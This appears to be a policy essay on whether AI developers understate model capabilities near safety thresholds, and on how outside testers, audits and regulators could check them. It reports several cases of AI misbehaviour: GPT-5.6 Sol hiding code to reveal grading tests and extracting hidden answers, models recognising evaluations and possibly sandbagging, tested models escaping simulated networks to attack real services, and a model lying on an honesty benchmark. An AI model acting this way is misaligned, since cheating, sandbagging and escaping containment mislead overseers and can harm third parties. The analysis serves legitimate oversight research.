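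Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework that, according to Gallagher, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company can thus make stricter promises in a voluntary policy than in the legally enforceable document.

Gallagher also describes a developer narrowing the scope of a rule. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The limit concerned dishonesty rather than a dangerous capability, but a developer could exempt a model from a capability threshold in the same way.

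### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic changed its rules more openly and more extensively. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic still promises some measures whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding measures, such as security against theft by well-resourced attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

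The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

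Anthropic also put less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. Every three to six months it now publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it is continuing. The policy no longer includes the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, which Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher. To reach it, a model would have to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

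In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous results.** Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high.
- **Little prospect of regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritise competitiveness.
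- **Requirements that one company could not meet.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security it describes was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic defends dropping the requirement to pause by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also cites the pressure the requirement created to deny dangerous capabilities. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because a worrying conclusion no longer forces a pause.

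In the earlier inequality, this lowers K, the cost of the obligation. A lower K should reduce underestimation because developers have less to gain from it, but it also means that an accurate rating leads to less protection for the public.

### What critics object to

Thezvi mainly objects that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Anthropic promises to make strong arguments about safety in some cases, but it also judges whether those arguments are strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that they are. Thezvi concludes that the policy is a plan that depends on trusting Anthropic.

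Others object that Anthropic broke a promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had always expected major changes. He also pointed to escape clauses, which let a developer continue if less careful competitors were about to overtake it.

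Anthropic's policy did have such a clause, but Anthropic had widened it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed one if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even before Anthropic dropped the commitment, it was therefore weaker than many people believed.

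Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were initially critical but became more positive. They had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they would rather Anthropic state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also value Anthropic's reports on models it uses only internally. But they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding similar reports.

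OpenAI's delay to Astra in August 2026 casts some doubt on one of Karnofsky's arguments, that no leading company would slow development significantly on its own because of such a policy. The delay shows that a threshold can interrupt development even when competitors keep going. But it lasted only weeks and followed a major security incident, so it is weak evidence that a company would pause for a year.

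### Telling a justified revision from an evasive one

Developers need to be able to correct bad rules, so a change alone is not evidence of evasion. Its timing, its direction and the reasons given for it can help readers judge whether it was evasive. The table lists these for the main cases and for an earlier Anthropic revision. That revision removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to Anthropic's systems, from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

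| Change | Timing | Direction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fiscal rules, 2005 | After France and Germany exceeded the limit | Looser exceptions, same 3% limit | Public negotiation and legislation |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days before it activated ASL-3 | Looser | Short reasons in a change log |
| OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | At the release of the first model affected | Looser than the table of safeguards | A note in the system card |
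| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Before any model was known to have crossed the thresholds that could force a pause | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Long public explanation |

OpenAI's note is the worst of these examples. The company explained its narrower reading of the rule only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the stricter reading would have covered, and the narrower reading removed an obligation that OpenAI admitted it was not ready to meet. OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule all along, and it disclosed the problem in the model's system card. But it could have applied the stricter reading to GPT-5.3-Codex and clarified the rule for later models. As of 18 August, OpenAI had promised to revise the framework but had not yet done so.

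Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic finished rating Opus 4.6 under the old policy, so the new one didn't help it avoid an obligation for that model. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year. But he wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the necessary security ready by then without something like a pause. Anthropic therefore changed the policy partly because it expected to reach those thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out the lower research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

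Anthropic openly gave up a commitment it no longer wanted to keep, instead of claiming to have kept it. Its reasons are substantial, and it later tightened part of the policy in April by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But people who relied on the old policy to restrain Anthropic when restraint became burdensome were right to conclude that the policy could not do so.

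Timing is an imperfect guide to why a developer changed a rule, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for its change in May 2025, though it would have been more convincing a year earlier. It said the danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. Published reasons are also imperfect evidence, since a company can nearly always find some. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, but nobody has to approve it.

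### What an audit of test scores would miss

Repeating OpenAI's cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.3-Codex would not have revealed the missing safeguards. An auditor could have confirmed every score and agreed with the High rating, because the dispute was about what the rating required. Similarly, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not change any model's score.

Changing a threshold can also let a developer avoid an obligation without leaving the usual signs of underestimation. Suppose a developer expects its next model to score 52, above the threshold of 50, and raises the threshold to 60 before testing. It can then report the 52 accurately. An outside test would give a similar score, and the developer's results would not cluster just below the threshold.

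To notice this, an auditor would have to check the rating and the safeguards against the version of the rules that applied before testing began. Even that would not be enough if the original rules required very little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because it designed the framework to be easy to follow.

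## Can outside tests show whether the bias exists?

The closest thing an AI model has to a published deficit figure is a second test by someone who bears no obligation if the model has crossed a threshold. The counterpart of the forecast error, for one model and one capability, is then

gap = independent result − developer's result

If a developer reports a score of 45 and an outside tester gets 52, the gap is +7. A positive gap means the developer reported less capability than the tester found. A ministry's deficit forecast can be checked against the actual deficit, but an outside score is only another estimate of capability and may itself be too low.

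### Why one positive gap proves little

The outsider in this example may have had better software, run the model for longer or tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, while the original had completed it in three of ten a month earlier in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before. Comparing its results with a developer's score for the older version would produce a positive gap even if the developer had tested carefully.

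Better software should raise the outside tester's score whether or not the model is near a threshold, but pressure to avoid an obligation should lower the developer's score mainly near one. Comparing the gaps between the two scores across models is therefore more informative than looking at any single gap. If outside scores average 4 points higher than developers' scores for models far from a threshold and 9 points higher for models near one, better software could explain 4 of those 9 points, but probably not the other 5.

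A comparison over time is stronger still. Suppose these were the average gaps before and after an obligation took effect:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | +4 | +10 | +6 |
| Far from it | +4 | +5 | +1 |

The gap between the testers' scores grew by 5 points more near the threshold than away from it. This comparison uses the difference-in-differences method, which Metz and colleagues applied to fiscal councils, and it removes any lasting difference between the testers. It can still mislead if something else changed near the threshold at the same time. For example, a developer that starts training its models to refuse dangerous biology questions will get lower biology scores unless it adjusts for the refusals.

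Researchers would also have to decide which models count as "near" the threshold. Sorting models by the developer's score would create a false sign of bias, because models just below the threshold include some that scored low by chance, and these would usually score higher on a second test. The German bank study had a similar problem when it sorted loans by reported risk. Sorting by a separate measurement, such as the previous model's score, would avoid this. A comparison with a capability that has no threshold, such as mathematics, would also help, because a developer can't avoid any obligation by understating it.

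### The paired results so far

Few published results can be paired this way. The table gives five pairs, including METR's old result for Claude Sonnet 3.6. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's system cards, which include summaries of outside tests.

| Model and capability | Developer | Outsider | Gap | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research | 0.21 | 0.51 (METR) | +0.30 | Same tasks, different set-up |
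| GPT-5.3-Codex, simulated networks | 80% | 86% (Irregular) | +6 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, virology | 55.5% | 53.5% (SecureBio) | −2.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking puzzles | 96.7% | 95.0% (AISI) | −1.7 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, virology | 60.2% | 57.8% (SecureBio) | −2.4 | Yes, on a pre-release version |

OpenAI's score for Astra is recalculated here because OpenAI and SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, treated refusals differently. OpenAI reports 55.78% when refusals count as wrong answers and 63.11% when they count as right ones, while SecureBio excluded any question the model refused. With OpenAI's reported figures, the gap (SecureBio's score minus OpenAI's) is +2.0 or −5.3 points. The difference between those figures implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding them gives a score of 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or 60.2%, and a gap of −2.4 points.

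Refusals can affect scores much more than this. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, which had an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% before adjusting for refusals and 90.00% after. If one tester made this adjustment and another didn't, their scores could differ widely even if both had seen the same answers.

None of the three negative gaps is clearly different from zero. A score on the 322 virology questions has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and AISI gives a margin of 9.8 points for its hacking result. The largest positive gap, for Claude Sonnet 3.6, is less likely to be due to chance, but the different set-ups could explain it.

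These pairs are also poorly suited to detecting the bias. Both virology scores are far above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, so lowering them by a few points could not have changed the rating. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The bias should appear where a developer placed a model just below a threshold, but those cases are harder to pair with outside results. For instance, OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, and one of its main tests in that category uses 41 bugs from its own research experiments, so outsiders can't repeat the test without the company's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did contribute to the assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, but its observation about the model's long analyses can't be compared numerically with OpenAI's scores.

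In the clearest comparison near a burdensome threshold, the developer found more capability than the outside tester did, which goes against the suspicion that developers underestimate. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, partly because the model broke into a well-defended browser without human guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had given Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12. Irregular tested without internet access. These conditions probably explain the different results, which show that a well-equipped developer can find capabilities that an outsider misses.

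### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol tried to get around some of the tasks. In one, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

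The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. If a developer had counted cheating as failure and an outside tester had discarded those attempts, the tester's estimate would have been at least 23 times the developer's, with no difference in the model's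 behaviour.

METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is only partly independent evidence, much like the European Commission's budget forecasts. METR gave no view on whether OpenAI was right to place Sol below the lower threshold, High.

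Testers may also catch different amounts of cheating. AISI treats the cheating rates it detects as lower bounds because its monitoring can miss cases. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of tasks and cheats successfully on another 20%. A developer that catches all the cheating reports 40%, while an outside tester that catches half of it reports 50%. The gap is +10 percentage points, although the developer's score is more accurate.

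### What else distorts the gap

Even the same outside tester can get different results for the same model. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol appear in OpenAI's July system card and again in Irregular's September report, where Sol serves as the comparison for Astra:

| Irregular's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 9.6% (19 of 197) | 15.0% (34 of 226) |
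| Simulated network attacks | 98% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% |

The set of real-world challenges had changed between the two, which may explain the rise in the first row. The other scores fell by 4 to 6 points. Since the model was the same, scores can evidently shift by about 5 points in either direction without any bias by the developer.

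Saturated tests, on which models score close to the maximum, hide differences between developers' results and outsiders'. Once OpenAI had reported 96.7% on its hacking puzzles, an outsider using the same puzzles could not have scored more than 3.3 points higher. OpenAI has since retired those puzzles, so researchers can't track that gap across models. METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is at the limit of what METR's method can measure.

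Outsiders also depend on developers for access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had the full reasoning text of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they could check Anthropic's models more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that when the company trained its open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible, it asked outsiders to review the method because few had the infrastructure to repeat the work. An outside test without such training could find less capability than the developer did, and so fail to reveal that the developer's own result was too low.

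OpenAI also gives some testers a selection of its own results. If these results influence the testers' judgement, the gap between their assessment and OpenAI's shrinks. In the same way, an outside budget forecaster takes on part of the ministry's bias when it moves its forecast towards the ministry's.

Sometimes there is no outside result. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test, and that it resumed most testing only around 1 October. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The model's system card gives Irregular's results on its hacking ability but none from AISI, possibly because of the pause.

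Models can recognise tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform in it. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

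If a model deliberately underperforms by the same amount for both testers, their results will match but will both be too low, just as comparisons between banks miss an understatement that they all share. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with deliberate underperformance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

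### How many assessments would be enough?

Suppose the average gap really is 5 points larger near a threshold than far from it, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 10. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. The number of assessments they need in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 ÷ 5)² ≈ 63

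The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Comparing two groups requires 126 assessments in total. The before-and-after design has four groups and a noisier estimate, so it needs about 126 in each group, or 504 in total.

Frankel and Schreger had 243 country-years in their main regression and still struggled to separate the effect of the deficit limit from that of large deficits. Frontier models are much scarcer, and AISI studied just over 30 systems in two years. If each system provided one gap, and half were near a threshold, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points or more. Reaching 126 systems at that rate would take about eight years, during which the models, tests and thresholds would all change.

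More careful measurement would help sooner. If both sides used the same questions, model version and scoring rules, the standard deviation might fall to 5 points, and 16 assessments per group would be enough. Researchers could also compare two capabilities of the same model, one near a threshold and one far from it, so that the effect of an outsider's generally better software would largely cancel out. With the original standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between a model's two gaps, this would take about 32 models. Not every model will have such a pair of capabilities, so finding 32 that do could take more than two years.

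These calculations assume that the bias is the same for every developer and threshold. If it appears only when an obligation would halt development, as it might under the incentive model, most of the assessments would be irrelevant, leaving a much smaller sample.

### What developers and testers would have to publish

A study of this kind would need the following records for every assessment:

- the exact model version, the date, and which safeguards were active;
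- the tools, computing time and number of attempts, including any runs that the tester discarded;
- the score on each question, with refusals and suspected cheating marked separately;
- the threshold and obligation that applied before testing began;
- the developer's rating and the outsider's own rating against that threshold.

The two ratings matter because a developer can report accurate scores and still interpret them too favourably. The scores would then match, and only the gap between ratings would reveal the bias. The developer and the outside testers should also record their results before seeing each other's. The study would need a list of all outside assessments, including unpublished ones, since developers or testers may be less willing to publish when their results differ.

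Current reports omit much of the information that a proposed reporting standard calls for. The standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers what a biology or chemistry test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares earlier reports with that standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23. Developers also reported the same virology test in different ways.

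Some of the missing detail is sensitive because publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon, and future models might learn the answers in training. But developers and outside testers could publish their scores by question number without revealing the questions, which would be enough to calculate the gap between their results on the same set.

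## Who checks developers' assessments today?

Outsiders can expose a rating that is too low only if they can test the model and publish the results. Of the checks that exist in the EU, the UK and the US in late 2026, only the EU's can force a developer to give outsiders access to a model. The others depend on the developer's agreement.

| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Publication | After an adverse finding |
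|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The office itself | The EU | Compulsory, and can include source code | Subject to confidentiality rules | The office can require safeguards or withdrawal, and the Commission can fine |
| Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice | The developer | Largely the developer | Whatever the test requires | Evaluators must protect confidential information | The developer decides what to do |
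| UK and US testing institutes | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | By agreement, often with fewer safeguards | Some results | Any change is voluntary |
| US review led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | The government | Taxpayers | Up to 30 days before release, by agreement | The threshold is secret | The developer can still release |
| METR's review for Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | Confidential documents | Anthropic had a veto | Any change is voluntary |
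| OpenAI's outside testers | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards | OpenAI approves work on unreleased models | OpenAI decides what to do |

### What the EU can compel

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office gained on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, such as the developer's reports on its models. If those are insufficient, or if a panel of scientific advisers raises an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If it then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for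 Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion.

These powers could apply to a rating that is too low because of weak testing. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise state-of-the-art elicitation, which must match what a relevant attacker could achieve and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. A signatory that tested carelessly would break this promise even if it sincerely believed the result. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, developers largely set their own testing standards in their frameworks.

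So far the Commission has preferred discussions with developers to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as the office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted to keep up a "constructive dialogue". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to the same outlet that Europe had responded to July's break-in at Hugging Face with silence.

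The office may also lack the staff to do much more, and fines of billions deter only developers that expect the office to check their assessments. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Code also requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their models. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, but the developer appoints them and has to give them enough information, time and computing power. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where a test needs it, access to the model's reasoning text or internal workings. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their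 permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. Among other conditions, the new model must not outscore the old one by more than a negligible margin on a set of quick benchmarks, which the developer runs and judges itself. If poor testing missed an improvement, it would also remove the requirement for an outside test that might have found it. This exception matters most for updates and smaller models, since a new flagship will usually beat its predecessor by too much to qualify.

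The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It can then go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible rule for a field with few evaluators, but it makes the check weakest when evaluators are scarce.

### American state laws

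Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, even though California's advisory group on AI policy had recommended one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators dropped this requirement when they brought the law into line with California's.

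Under both laws, large developers must instead publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Developers also choose the evaluators, set their pay and decide what to show them, and neither law imposes any consequence if an evaluator disagrees with the developer. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the act, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. A bill introduced in July 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add outside verification.

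In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

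The developer will hire the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there, so auditors may gain from a reputation for leniency. The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its framework, held the right meetings and applied the safeguards for the rating it chose, without testing whether the rating was right.

### Government testers who need permission

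The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test unreleased models because developers let them. AISI focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. It argues that state bodies can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. AISI publishes some of its results, but it cannot delay a release.

CAISI works in a similar way. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the companies can choose to improve their products in response. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).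 Some of its findings reach the public only through a developer's own safety documents, as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

An executive order in June 2026 began a second American arrangement. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

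The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). In practice, a developer may find it hard to refuse the government, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can't tell how much pressure developers are under. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to all AI models but has not said which companies are taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

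The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The NSA has less reason than a developer to want a low result, because it doesn't bear the developer's obligations. But because the threshold is secret, the public can't compare the NSA's decisions with the developers' own ratings.

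### A review that the company could veto

METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented example of a private check. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document containing an internal review of Anthropic's risk report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and the questions from its staff survey. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the published version of another report and answered more than two dozen questions.

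METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April, and published the review on 8 May. Anthropic examined the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement with METR, mainly to remove sensitive information. It made no redactions, and METR could have told readers if it had.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR says this was because the review process is still a pilot, and it aims to limit companies to redactions in future. Anthropic allowed this review to be published even though it called the company's evidence inadequate. A veto can still influence a review that nobody blocks, because reviewers who want to publish have a reason to soften their wording, though there is no sign that METR did. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so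 outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared.

METR's account of the terms does not mention who paid or any duty on Anthropic to act on criticism. METR expected the company to correct its report but had no way to make it do so.

The terms may already be improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with their participation. The companies could redact information, but METR sent them the final draft to notify them and did not ask for approval. A company that disliked its results could still have withdrawn, though its absence might have been conspicuous.

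Companies can also choose not to request an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its right to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report, as thezvi points out.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work in its 2025 account of external testing. Some organisations run their own evaluations, some review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5, and those working on biology and cybersecurity got versions both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning text, which can reveal when the model is deliberately underperforming.

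OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please the company. But OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, and a tester that wants another contract or early access to the next model may hesitate to embarrass it.

Testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the tester's own work based on them. At least one excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. A tester under those terms could therefore repeat its tests after release and publish the results without approval, but any warning would come too late to affect the launch.

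OpenAI has sometimes answered its reviewers in public. After outsiders reviewed its worst-case tests of an open-weight model in 2025, it published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. This resembles "comply or explain", a duty to follow an independent body's finding or publicly explain why not, but OpenAI did so voluntarily.

### The security cost of outside testing

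Outsiders often test versions of a model that have some safeguards switched off, and these versions can do more damage if a test goes wrong. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testers. At one of them, AISI, models in a test that began on 25 July went beyond the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and used real internet services. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

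At Irregular, a configuration mistake gave models internet access during an exercise meant to run offline. One model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and began an audit.

These incidents made outside testing scarcer at a bad time, since AISI's riskiest cybersecurity tests were still paused when OpenAI released Astra. Better containment will also cost money, which could push out smaller evaluators. That could make it easier for developers to use the Code's exception for those that can't find an outside evaluator.

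OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and decides when a test must stop. These procedures clearly need some tightening, but a developer could cite the same security concerns to refuse a test whose result it feared, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concerns were genuine. Leaving the testing to developers would not be safer, since the most serious incident of the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's own test environment.

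### Who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold?

AISI, CAISI and METR do part of a fiscal council's job for AI models by making their own estimates of what the models can do. Publishing is harder for them because many evaluators need a developer's consent to access a model, report on it, or both, whereas a fiscal council can criticise a budget without the finance ministry's approval.

Most councils also judge whether a budget complies with the fiscal rules, but no outside body has the job of declaring publicly that a model has crossed the capability threshold on which the developer's obligations depend. The NSA's director comes close, but that decision covers only hacking ability, uses a secret threshold and leads to a request for early access, not a duty to add safeguards. The AI Office could conclude that a developer has misjudged a serious risk and order it to act, but it does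 not have to give an opinion on every model, as councils must for every budget.

In July, critics argued that OpenAI's internal research model had reached the Critical threshold, but they had no authority to settle the question. OpenAI had that authority and published no rating.

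## How should an independent assessment body be designed?

A body with the power to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold would face many of the problems that fiscal councils have faced. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 councils at the end of 2024, with staffs ranging from 3 people to more than 200. It covers each council's legal framework, which can differ from how governments treat the council. The European Commission's *Capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), which covers the 31 councils then operating in the EU, is a better guide to practice. The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* give 22 recommendations, based mostly on experience and judgement. The evidence on councils' effects is too tentative to show which design works best.

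### Produce a rating, endorse one or comment on one

Five EU councils produce the economic forecast behind their government's budget. Fourteen endorse someone else's forecast, and the councils in Finland and France only assess it. Councils are less involved in forecasting the budget balance. About half endorse or assess that forecast before parliament votes, most of them without making a full forecast of their own.

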